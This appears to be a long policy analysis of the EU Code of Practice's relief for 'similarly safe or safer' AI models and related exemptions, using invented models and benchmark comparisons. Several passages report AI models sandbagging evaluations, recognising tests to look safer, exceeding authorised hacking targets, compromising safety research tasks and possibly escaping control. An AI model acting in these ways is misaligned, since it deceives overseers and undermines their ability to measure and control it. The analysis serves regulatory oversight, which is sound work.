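The condition on known differences is the broadest. It covers architecture, capabilities, propensities (what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do), affordances and safety mitigations, and the list isn't exhaustive.

The word "known" is a weakness in the test, because a company that hasn't looked for differences may not know of any. The Code limits this problem by requiring state-of-the-art evaluations of every model, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so a company should discover most of what is new in its own model. The company may still know little about a rival's model, and a safety margin of a few points is a poor substitute for knowing how the rival trained that model to behave.

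### A worked comparison

Suppose one company makes both Alder and Cedar, two of the invented models from the Californian example, and Alder is a valid reference. The company uses large benchmarks and has set a margin of three points, so Cedar has to score at least three points below Alder on every test.

| Risk | Test | Alder | Cedar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking challenges | 40 | 47 | Fails |
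| Cyber offence | Exploiting known software flaws | 35 | 31 | Passes |
| Biological weapons | Virology questions | 50 | 44 | Passes |
| Biological weapons | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 62 | 55 | Passes |
| Harmful manipulation | Persuading people in a short conversation | 30 | 25 | Passes |

If the company finds no new scenarios and no important differences, Cedar qualifies as similarly safe or safer for the risks of biological weapons and manipulation. It doesn't qualify for cyber offence, because it must score lower than the accepted model on every relevant test and it scores seven points higher on one. The company could argue that this increase is minor, but seven points on a direct test of hacking is hard to dismiss.

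The company might look for a more convenient reference. Suppose it also sells a coding version of Alder, which scores 50 on the hacking challenges, to customers whose identity it has checked. Cedar scores only 47, but it will be open to everyone. The company can't combine the coding version's high score with the public version's open access, because the Code's glossary defines "model" in a comparison as a single version. Cedar scores too high when compared with the public version, and its wider access is a known difference from the coding version that could increase the risk.

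The same rule requires the company to make a separate case for each version of Cedar it sells. It is unclear what happens to the relief if only some versions qualify. A risk assessment normally covers all the versions that contribute to the risk, including the most advanced and the least restricted, so the safest reading is that those versions must qualify too.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose Cedar's biology scores stay the same, but the company gives it weaker refusal training, so it agrees more often to help with dangerous requests. The benchmark condition may not detect the change, and could even show it in the wrong direction, because a model that refuses test questions gets a lower score. The condition on known differences covers the change because it explicitly includes safety mitigations.

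Whether the change matters depends on why the company accepted Alder. If Alder couldn't give useful help even with its safeguards removed, a weaker Cedar probably can't either, and its refusals matter little. But if Alder could give serious help, and the company accepted it only because it reliably refuses, Cedar's slightly lower score is weak evidence that it is as safe.

Small differences in how often models refuse can matter over repeated attempts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers can get past models' safeguards about half the time within ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. If that rate were doubled for Cedar, the attackers' chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts would rise from 50% to about 76%. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn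 from failure, but a company still can't treat a few extra percentage points of compliance as negligible just because the capability scores are equal.

Next, suppose Cedar keeps Alder's safeguards but gains access to biological design software, and its virology score rises from 44 to 53. That is above Alder's 50. The company responds by giving Alder the same software for the test, which lifts Alder to 58, so Cedar is behind again. This is a fair comparison of the underlying models, but the company accepted the risk of Alder without the software. Under the glossary, a version with different tools can be a different version, so the baseline should remain 50 and Cedar should fail. (If Alder's customers could already connect the software themselves, the company should have tested Alder with it in the first place, and 58 would be the right baseline.)

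In principle, the Code handles this case well, because the condition on known differences covers affordances and the elicitation rules require tests to match the tools that the company expects people to use. It works less well after release. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) points out that affordances depend on the interface and the users as well as the model. A company can compare the tools it supplies, but it can't test tools that customers haven't built yet.

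Finally, suppose the company publishes Cedar's weights, while Alder runs only on the company's servers. Cedar's scores and refusal training are unchanged, but anyone can now train away the refusals or add new skills, without the company filtering or logging what they do. Bengio and colleagues also describe studies in which models fine-tuned for one harmful purpose began to behave harmfully in unrelated contexts. In one, models trained to write insecure code gave malicious advice on unrelated topics.

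Open release should usually fail both the scenario condition and the condition on known differences. The Code lists "release and distribution strategies" among the sources of systemic risk, though not among the examples in Appendix 2.2. METR's template is clearer because it adds differences in "use context". An exception is when the company accepted Alder because it was incapable of serious harm even with no safeguards and after determined fine-tuning, since Cedar's open release would then add much less risk.

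### The same model with two scores

The benchmark condition assumes that a lower score means a less capable model. It might only mean that the company ran the test differently.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. It doesn't measure danger, but it gives unusually clear evidence of how much a score can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The model scored 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. If a company used the higher score as its baseline and then tested the same model on the standard harness, theTheta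 score would be about 37 points lower even though the model hadn't changed.

Journalists made a similar mistake. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison, which TNW had also published, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra's comparable score was 62.7%.

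In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already complained that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history became long. Changing those two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation is specific, and the large gap that ARC Prize later measured for Astra supports it.

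Both models in a comparison therefore need the same harness, reasoning effort and computing budget. Astra's score on the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending only on reasoning effort. A shared set-up can still mislead if it holds one model back more than the other. Suppose Alder scores 50 and a new model 40 on a basic harness, but good memory features raise Alder's score to 55 and the new model's to 65. The new model would pass on the basic harness but fail under the conditions in which people will use it. The sensible course is to run both models on a common harness, and then each with its best available set-up.

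Samwald and colleagues don't expressly require matching set-ups. But the Code requires a company to test under the conditions of expected use, and its definition of a valid test mentions "controlling for confounding variables". A different harness is plainly a confounding variable. The company must also describe its elicitation in the Model Report, so the AI Office could spot an obvious mismatch.

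The rules are good, but the company's incentives work against them. The company gains if it draws out everything the reference model can do and puts slightly less effort into testing the new one. Mistakes in the other direction mostly harm the company. For example, if it reuses an old score from when testers got less out of the reference model, the baseline is too low and the new model is more likely to fail.

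Published scores for a rival's model are especially risky as a baseline. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results, partly because they depend on internal testing software and large computing budgets. A company should run the rival's model itself, because comparing its own ordinary test run with one of these published results would make its model look safer than it is.

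### What a lower score can hide

METR warns in its template that there isn't "a clear mapping from benchmark scores to capacity for real-world harm". One reason is that a total score doesn't show which tasks a model can do. Suppose making a pathogen involves five difficult steps, and a benchmark has ten tasks for each. Alder solves every task for the first four steps and none for the fifth, so it scores 80%. A new model solves every task for the first, second and fifth steps, and scores 60%. Its score is lower, but it can help with the one step that Alder's users couldn't complete. The condition on known differences covers this case if somebody checks more than the total score.

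Another problem is that a test can become too easy to show differences between models. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort, although the same settings scored far apart on the standard harness. Two models that both score 98% on an old biology quiz could differ greatly on a harder one. The requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks addresses this well, since a test that every good model passes is hard to call state of the art.

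A model might also behave differently because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. The study then measured how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

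Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which is different from acting on that recognition unprompted. The evidence on whether recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous remarks about being tested with more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites an experiment in which researchers changed how often a model complied with harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), however, reports that adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. These remarks are also an incomplete guide to whether a model has recognised a test, because it can do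 so without mentioning it.

If both models reacted to tests in the same way, the errors might largely cancel out. That is unlikely when the new model is a generation newer than its reference and better at recognising tests. A small new model may be less affected, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the ability to recognise tests also grows with model size.

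In capability tests, the concern is sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms. If Cedar could score 55 on virology but holds back and scores 44, it passes because Alder scored 50. Researchers have shown that a model can behave differently when it is being tested. They trained one to add type hints (labels that describe data) to its Python code in evaluations but not in normal use, then reduced this behaviour by adjusting the model's internal activity. The experiment doesn't show how often released models sandbag, because the researchers trained the behaviour on purpose and used type hints as a harmless stand-in for hiding a dangerous skill.

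The Code's elicitation rules cover sandbagging and suggest fine-tuning as one remedy. A developer with full access to its own model can fine-tune it on the task and inspect its internal activity, which addresses sandbagging on capability tests fairly well, though not with certainty. A company testing a rival's model through a programming interface can do much less. But if that reference model underperforms, the baseline will be too low, which makes the comparison stricter for the new model.

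### Why loss of control is the hardest risk to compare

Loss of control depends on what a model tends to do as well as on what it can do, and a weaker model can have worse tendencies.

OpenAI's recent models Sol and Astra are a possible example, because which one appears safer depends on the test. In figures collected by the programmer Simon Willison, Astra scored higher than Sol on two hacking benchmarks, with 100% against 78.5% on ExploitBench and 42.4% against 30.3% on ExploitGym. But OpenAI also tested whether the models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. Without its production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. If Astra were the reference model, Sol would pass both hacking comparisons but be far more likely to go beyond its target. This is a single test by the developer, which designed it after an incident in which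 its agents attacked another company. A different test could rank the models the other way, which would make them harder to compare.

Tendencies can also change sharply from one model to the next. According to Simula, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. A company can't assume that a new model behaves as well as its predecessor just because the same people trained both.

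The condition on known differences does name propensities, so a company that knew about a result like Sol's couldn't ignore it. But such results may be hard to discover, because most of the example benchmarks for loss of control in METR's template measure what a model can do, such as AI research, copying itself to other computers or devising ways around oversight, rather than whether it would do these things unasked. Risk tiers needn't take propensities into account either. The reference model may therefore have been accepted with little evidence about its propensities, leaving little to compare a later model against.

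Companies can test for misbehaviour, but the kinds that matter may be rare. If a model does nothing wrong in 100 test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3%, which at a million tasks a day would mean 30,000 incidents daily. Lowering that upper limit to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without misbehaviour, and that many runs of a long autonomous task would not be a light-weight test.

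Test recognition is also most harmful when measuring how a model would normally behave. Fine-tuning can help reveal a hidden skill, but it is of little use here because it changes the behaviour being measured. A low rate of misbehaviour could mean that the new model is better behaved than its reference or better at noticing tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked so often that it was being tested. A company's quick benchmark comparison can hardly support a conclusion that a specialist could not reach.

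The safety margin doesn't solve this, because nobody knows how large a margin would compensate for a model that behaves well only when watched. A company has a much stronger case if it accepted the reference model because that model couldn't escape or undermine human control even if it tried. A new model that is clearly weaker at all the relevant skills couldn't do so either, whatever its tendencies. But if the company accepted the reference model because it seemed well behaved, lower capability scores add very little, and it would be wiser to bring in outside evaluators than to claim the relief.

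## Relief for models that trail public, rival or frontier models

Under the EU Code, a company that wants lighter rules normally has to compare its model with a reference model whose provider has assessed and accepted its risks. Four other rules use an existing model for comparison, whether or not anyone has judged it safe.

| Rule | Compared with | What the developer is spared | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
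| US AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025, withdrawn in May) | The most powerful open-weight model | Export licences for the model's weights | The exporter |
| Commitment 6 of the Code | Any one downloadable model | The Code's security duties | The developer |
| Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act | The most advanced models | All the systemic-risk duties | The European Commission |
| Marginal-risk clauses in developers' own frameworks | Rivals' models | Some of its own safeguards | The developer |

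### Accepted risk and existing risk

Most of the rules in the table depend not on acceptance but on what the new model adds to a danger that is already there. If A is the existing model and B the new one, then:

> Added risk = R(A and B together) − R(A alone)

If the added risk is close to zero, restricting B protects nobody, however dangerous A is.

Showing that a model adds little risk does not show that its own risk is acceptable, or vice versa. An open-weight model that could help a novice build a biological weapon would be far too dangerous to serve as a safe reference model, yet a weaker model might add almost nothing to the danger. Conversely, a model whose own risk is acceptable can still add to the total. If society accepts a one in 1,000 chance of disaster per year from each model, and 50 independent models each just meet that limit, the combined chance is about 5% a year.

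The argument from existing risk also depends on the existing model staying available. That is a safe assumption for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. But if a rival's model runs only on the rival's servers, the rival could add safeguards next week or a regulator could order a recall. Two companies could even excuse weak safeguards by citing each other's models. Each would be right that its own model adds little risk while the other's remains available, but a regulator could remove most of the risk by making both companies improve their safeguards.

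### Weaker than a model anyone can download

The US Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, mostly concerned exports of advanced chips. It also required licences to export the weights of closed models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. The requirement did not apply to open weights, or to the weights of a closed model that was less powerful than the best open-weight model. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, so the comparison with open-weight models was never really tested.

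Its logic was sound for an export control, because the licence was meant to stop foreign rivals from obtaining a capability, and it can't do that if they can already download something better.

Commitment 6 of the Code applies similar logic to model theft. It normally requires a company to name the attackers it intends to keep out, including outside groups and insiders, and to adopt security measures strong enough to stop them. But a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters anyone can download. The Code does not require anyone to have assessed that downloadable model, and it sets no safety margin for the comparison.

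A thief's gain is roughly the difference between the stolen model and the best free one, or nothing if the free one is better. Cedar, the invented model from the earlier examples, scores 44 on virology, while Fir, an invented open-weight model, scores 60, so a would-be bioterrorist has no reason to steal Cedar. But Cedar scores 47 on hacking and Fir only 45. Whether Cedar is "inferior" depends on whether the word refers to overall ability or to every ability that matters for a systemic risk, which the Code doesn't specify. Comparing every dangerous ability fits the purpose better, because a criminal who wants a hacking tool doesn't care about Cedar's overall ability.

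On that reading, the "at least one model" requirement can be too strict. If a second open-weight model scored 55 on hacking and 30 on virology, a thief could use Fir for virology and the second model for hacking, and would gain little from stealing Cedar. Cedar still wouldn't qualify, because neither open model beats it at both.

The exemption can also be too generous, because a model with lower scores may still let attackers do things the higher-scoring model can't. For example, on a test with 100 software flaws, Fir might find 40 and Cedar 35, with 25 found by both. An attacker who already has Fir could then find ten more flaws by stealing Cedar.

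A more serious problem is that Commitment 6 covers unauthorised access as well as theft. An insider could alter Cedar so that it adds hidden weaknesses to the code it writes for customers. A thief could also study the stolen weights to find prompts that reliably hijack Cedar, then use them against a bank that has built its customer-service agent on it. Fir's existence doesn't protect Cedar's customers from either attack. The drafters could have exempted weaker models only from the measures against theft and kept those against tampering.

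The damage from this gap is probably limited. A company that has spent tens of millions of euros on a closed model has commercial reasons to guard it, and Article 55 of the AI Act still requires adequate cybersecurity even when the Code exempts the company. A company that relies on the exemption must therefore show in some other way that its security is adequate, and it must still report serious breaches. But the AI Office may find it hard to tell why a company considers itself exempt, because Measure 7.3 requires a written justification for using the "similarly safe or safer model" concept but not for using the exemption in Commitment 6.

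The exemption can also end suddenly. If an update lifts Cedar above every open-weight model, the Code's full security duties apply with no grace period. Building strong security can take months, and an intruder who entered the company's network while Cedar was exempt may still be there. A company that expects its model to overtake the open models soon would be unwise to rely on the exemption, even though the Code allows it.

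Both rules also let whoever publishes the strongest weights change the threshold for every other developer. If a laboratory outside the EU released a very capable model, every weaker closed model would qualify for the exemption in Commitment 6, even if the release was reckless. That is uncomfortable but mostly correct for theft, because guarding weaker weights against thieves can't undo the damage from the reckless release.

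### Behind the most advanced models

The AI Act uses the frontier as a baseline for which models are subject to systemic-risk duties. Article 51 covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that clearly trails the leaders should therefore fall outside these duties, but the presumption based on training computation often means that they apply anyway.

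Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider whose model meets or will meet the compute threshold can argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider can submit these arguments with its notification to the Commission, which is due within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or the provider learning that it will. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the duties for models with systemic risk apply.

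This is the broadest relief in the table and the only one that a regulator has to grant. A provider that gets it is free of every duty in Article 55, including risk assessment, incident reporting and security, whereas the Code's relief for similarly safe or safer models mainly removes outside checks. Requiring a regulator's approval is sensible here because the public loses more from a mistaken exemption when it covers every duty.

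The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. The provider can ask for a reassessment after at least six months if it gives new reasons. The Commission's guidelines on these rules don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider that disagrees with the Commission about what counts as trailing the frontier could therefore take the dispute to court.

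Trailing the leading models may not be enough to justify relief. The definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the leaders, but a provider contesting under Article 52 has to argue that its model presents no systemic risk. As the frontier moves, a model can fall behind the leaders and still present that risk because, as with the Code's date rule, a widening gap doesn't make an old ability harmless. A model that scores 55 on a test of dangerous biological skill gives a would-be attacker the same help whether the best models score 50 or 80.

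The main reason to relax the rules for a model that has fallen behind is that society may have adapted to its abilities. Software companies can use stronger models to find and repair the flaws that the weaker model could exploit, so a two-year-old hacking ability may have become less dangerous. This argument is less convincing for biological weapons, because stockpiling vaccines or getting every supplier to screen orders for synthetic DNA takes years and doesn't happen just because the leading models have improved. A provider that contests its model's classification should have to explain why the danger has fallen, as well as how far behind the model is.

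Someone also has to decide which models count as the most advanced, and on which tests. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that providers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means, and that the AI Office has little power over definitions it must enforce. She proposes a public taxonomy that would show providers' choices, such as what they count as conclusive evidence or when they stop testing, without dictating those choices. That would help here because a provider that wants its model to look far behind can choose the tests on which it does worst. However, the Office can run its own evaluations.

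Narrow models can avoid the duties more easily. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Models that are good at only a few tasks, such as playing chess, forecasting the weather or transcribing speech, are out of scope. Dogwood, the invented biology model, can do many things badly, so it would probably still count as general-purpose. But a model that could only design proteins would probably fall outside these rules, and its developer wouldn't have to compare it with anything. Such a model could be more dangerous than a mediocre chatbot, though leaving it out may be reasonable for a law about general-purpose AI.

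Deciding cases one by one could be slow if many more companies pass the threshold than the 5 to 15 the drafting chairs had in mind. The Commission could raise the threshold instead. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note seen by the news service MLex listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and the criteria for systemic risk as a lower one.

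Raising the threshold would be quick and predictable. If the Commission moved it from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, every model in between would lose the presumption on the same day. But in its guidelines, the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Some of those models might be unusually capable for their size, and the Commission would have to find and designate them itself. It has put off the criteria that would help it identify them.

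### Relaxing safeguards because of a rival

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer relax its own safeguards because other developers' models already pose comparable risk. Unlike the other rules, it is written by the developer it applies to, and it may remove safeguards, not just testing or paperwork.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its requirements for a dangerous capability if another developer releases a model that has the capability but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause. Anthropic justified the clause by saying that the extra risk attributable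 to it would be small, and promised to press the US government for regulation if it ever used the clause.

The AI Office discussed such clauses with Signatories on 17 July 2026, at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce. It told them to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. That article describes a company that considers advancing its models' capabilities because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe systems, while CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes one that considers changing its approach to safety. These are different responses, because a company can build a stronger model to match a rival without removing any safeguards.

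Digital Magazin, a German trade publication, dates the Office's report on the meeting to 3 August and describes stricter conditions. A company would have to document which rival model it was using as a reference and which checks it would still carry out, and the Office could reject the evidence. Neither of CADE's summaries mentions these details, so they may be the magazine's own interpretation. The magazine also believes the Office has yet to settle who decides whether a rival's model is really less safe.

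Leading developers often catch up with one another within months, so a rival having an equally capable model cannot by itself count as "exceptional circumstances". An exceptional case would presumably involve a rival that has released a seriously dangerous capability with little protection, and no realistic prospect that the rival or a regulator will correct this soon.

The Code gives companies little support for these clauses. Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed only if it has found "the systemic risks stemming from the model" acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires companies to define their risk tiers by what their own model can do, which a rival's release doesn't change. The Framework must also be state-of-the-art, and one competitor's carelessness doesn't lower that standard. A company could still argue that a risk which exists anyway doesn't stem from its model, and cite Measure 3.1, which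 suggests studying the capabilities of other models on the market. But the text would probably have supported a stricter position than the Office took.

Samwald and colleagues require a company to record every update to its Framework, including any that relaxes it, in a changelog that explains what changed and why. The company must also give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

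### Whether one more source adds risk

For misuse, the risk a new model adds depends on how well existing models are protected. Suppose three companies offer equally dangerous models. Xenon and Zinc each block 95% of attackers, and a newcomer, Yttrium, blocks 60%. An attacker tries all three, and the chances of getting past each are independent.

| Situation | Xenon blocks | Yttrium blocks | Zinc blocks | Attacker succeeds at least once |
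|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Yttrium's release | 95% | Not available | 95% | 10% |
| After Yttrium's release | 95% | 60% | 95% | 46% |
| After Xenon and Zinc relax | 70% | 60% | 65% | 73% |

Yttrium does the most damage, but Xenon and Zinc then add another 27 percentage points. Both stay more protective than Yttrium, as a clause like OpenAI's would require. That condition prevents companies from becoming less protective than the least careful one, but it still lets them drop almost to its level. OpenAI's separate condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, should rule out both changes in this example. It therefore provides most of the protection, but it is also harder to check.

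If Yttrium blocked nobody, the attacker would succeed every time, and the other companies' safeguards would make no difference. The argument from existing risk is strongest in this case, and an open-weight model whose safeguards people can strip out comes close to it. But of 1,000 people who want to misuse a model, perhaps only 100 have the hardware and skill to run a large open-weight model without its safeguards. If a company removed the safeguards from a free chatbot of the same ability, the other 900 would gain access too. Fewer people would gain access if an easy-to-use website already offered the open model without safeguards, so a company making this argument would need evidence about who can already use the alternative.

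This is why the argument works better for theft. Someone who can steal a model's weights and run them can usually run an open-weight model too, so having one available reduces what they gain from the theft. The people whom a chatbot's safeguards stop are often less able to run an open-weight model themselves.

The argument is weakest for loss of control. An attacker needs only one model that helps, so a second may make no difference, but each additional model adds its own chance of an accident. If each of ten independently operated models has a 1% chance per year of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes in a given year is nearly 10%. Manipulation is more like loss of control than like theft, since each additional service can reach more people.

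A company could reply that its model takes work away from less safe ones. Suppose a rival's agents cause four serious incidents per million tasks, and the company's agents cause one. If half of the company's next million tasks would otherwise have gone to the rival, its release adds one incident and prevents two. If only a tenth would have gone to the rival, the release adds one and prevents 0.4, so the total rises. This is a reasonable argument for a careful company to compete, but it depends on how much of the model's use is new. It is a poor argument for weakening safeguards, because the benefit comes from the company's model being safer than its rival's.

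## How the EU provision has been applied since August 2025

Signatories have been able to use the Code's lighter rules for similarly safe or safer models since August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. METR updated its example Framework, which signatories can use as a template, on 13 August and again on 18 November, and both versions have a section on these models. METR wrote the Framework from the point of view of an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the Code and less on its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview of twelve companies' published policies.

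### The procedure in METR's template

A developer that followed the November version would go through these steps:

1. It lists the new model's systemic risks, including the four compulsory ones.
2. For each risk, it looks for an earlier model that meets the conditions for a safe reference model.
3. It compares the two models' risk scenarios, their scores on quick benchmarks and any other known differences, with a safety margin for uncertainty.
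4. If the new model passes for a risk, the developer can cut back outside evaluation, monitoring after release and publication for that risk. Every other risk gets a full assessment.
5. It records its reasons and evidence in the Model Report, keeps watching for unexpected behaviour and revises its decision if new information emerges.

METR corrected the fourth step between the two versions. The August version listed lighter testing as a benefit of qualifying, while the November version lists lighter tests as something a developer must still do to confirm that the model "remains within established bounds". This is closer to the Code, which does not expressly let a company reduce its internal testing. But the November version is still inconsistent. In one place the developer promises a full assessment before every release, and in another only for risks on which the model doesn't qualify. A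 company that copied the template would be safer keeping the promise to do a full assessment before every release.

METR's template is also looser than the Code on monitoring and reporting. The Code drops the requirement to give outside evaluators free access after release, but it keeps the other monitoring requirements, and the company must still write a Model Report with an extra justification. The template is stricter than the Code's literal wording about publication because the developer leaves out information only about the risks on which the model qualifies, which is a sensible reading of a badly drafted measure.

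METR doesn't recommend the template as a safety policy. In the November version, it says it does not believe the text is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. The Code requires a state-of-the-art Framework, so by METR's judgement a company that only filled in the blanks would not meet that requirement.

### How OpenAI uses the concept

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices align with the Code and with California's SB 53. The framework mentions similarly safe or safer models once, as a reason not to update a Model Report at the six-month point. The table compares the framework's three exceptions with those in the Code.

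| Reason not to update | The Code, as METR restates it | OpenAI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | Capabilities, propensities and affordances are all unchanged since the last report | Capabilities have not "materially changed" since the last update |
| A replacement is coming | The company will release a more capable model in less than a month | The company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month |
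| The model is similarly safe or safer | It qualifies for every identified risk | It qualifies under Appendix 2.2 |

OpenAI's first exception is wider than the Code's. Suppose an update doesn't change a model's test scores but makes it twice as likely to exceed its instructions. The Code's exception doesn't apply because the model's propensities have changed, but OpenAI's could. OpenAI separately promises a new assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. That should cover changes the company knows about, but the six-month assessment could also reveal changes nobody has noticed.

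The third exception omits the condition that the model must qualify for *every* risk. Appendix 2.2 applies to one risk at a time, so on a literal reading, a model that qualified only for biological weapons could be exempt from the whole update. OpenAI may not have intended this. It describes the document as a public summary of its EU Framework, and the full version could well be more precise.

OpenAI's wording is helpful in that it measures change since the last update to the Model Report, so several small improvements count together. SB 53 is unclear on this point.

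Harmful manipulation could stop OpenAI from using the third exception. The company calls its approach to this risk "exploratory", publishes no tiers for it, and argues that monitoring after release often works better against manipulation than testing before release. But the Code's six-month relief requires a model to pass the benchmark condition for every identified risk, and it can't pass for manipulation unless somebody tests both the model and its reference on it. OpenAI could run a few persuasion tests, though it would have to show that they were state-of-the-art. Other Signatories may face the same problem. Signatories discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios at the third meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

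The missing tiers could also affect which OpenAI models can serve as references. To qualify, a model released after the Code came out must have completed the full process, which includes measurable tiers for manipulation. If the unpublished Framework has no such tiers either, the AI Office could reasonably doubt that any newer OpenAI model qualifies. The date rule exempts older models such as o3 from this requirement.

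OpenAI is vaguer about the most valuable relief, the exemption from outside evaluation before release. It says it "may" seek outside input, including from independent evaluators, but doesn't explain which models it would release without that input. It also doesn't say who in the company decides that a model is similarly safe or safer. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on whether risks are acceptable, and the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, so presumably one of them would be involved.

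### Why public silence proves little

In the framework, OpenAI doesn't identify any model as similarly safe or safer. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI's 31 July statement about its compliance with the Code, doesn't mention the concept either. This doesn't show that OpenAI has never used the provision. A Signatory has to explain in the Model Report why the provision applies, but that report goes to the AI Office. A qualifying model also needs no published summary, which is one of the documents in which the public might have learned that the provision had been used.

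If there is an even chance that a company has used the provision, and one in ten companies that use it would announce it, then a company's silence lowers that chance only from 50% to about 47%. System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with major models, may give some indication. But a card that reports no outside testing is ambiguous, because the company may have failed to find a qualified evaluator or may have done the testing without reporting it.

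### Similar reasoning under other names

A company can reach much the same result without calling a model similarly safe. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by capability. Before release, it runs automated tests to see whether a model may have reached a new tier. When it analyses whether a model has crossed a threshold, it also considers slower evidence, such as expert red-teaming and third-party evaluations. It mentions stress-testing safeguards for models that are approaching or have reached a new tier.

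This sounds like a reference-model provision, with the tier in place of the reference model. If earlier models have already reached a tier and OpenAI has suitable safeguards for it, a new model in the same tier raises fewer questions. But tiers are broad, and a model could become much more dangerous while staying in the same one. A model reaches OpenAI's second tier for hacking if it can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or find useful software flaws by itself. It reaches the third if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction.

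Suppose the second tier covers scores from 40 to 70 on a hacking test, and Alder scores 45 while its successor scores 65. Both are in the second tier, but a 20-point rise would fail the comparison in Appendix 2.2. A company that used its tiers to decide which models need outside evaluation could therefore exempt models that the Code does not.

OpenAI does build some caution into its tiers. If it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it. It also treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. So if Alder scores 50 and Birch scores 44 in one round, Birch isn't necessarily weaker.

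Developers also need to decide when to check a model again. Under METR's template, the developer runs lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods), after each stage of later training, and before giving the model new tools or using it for important internal work. If effective compute grew fourfold in a year, the first trigger alone would require a check about every six months. OpenAI gives itself more discretion, saying it "may" run lighter tests "from time to time", for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risk profile has materially changed.

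METR's triggers are easier to check, because an official can ask whether the developer ran a test after a particular doubling. They could also require tests after changes that turn out not to matter. That wastes little effort when the tests are automated, and a developer that tests only when it has reason to suspect a change may test too late.

### Could GPT-6.1 Sol qualify?

A cheaper model that performs almost as well as its maker's flagship is the most natural candidate for lighter rules. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which reportedly comes close to GPT-6 Astra, is a useful test case, whether or not OpenAI has tried to use the provision for it.

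Astra came out too late for the date rule, so it would first need a completed assessment and a Model Report to qualify as the reference model.

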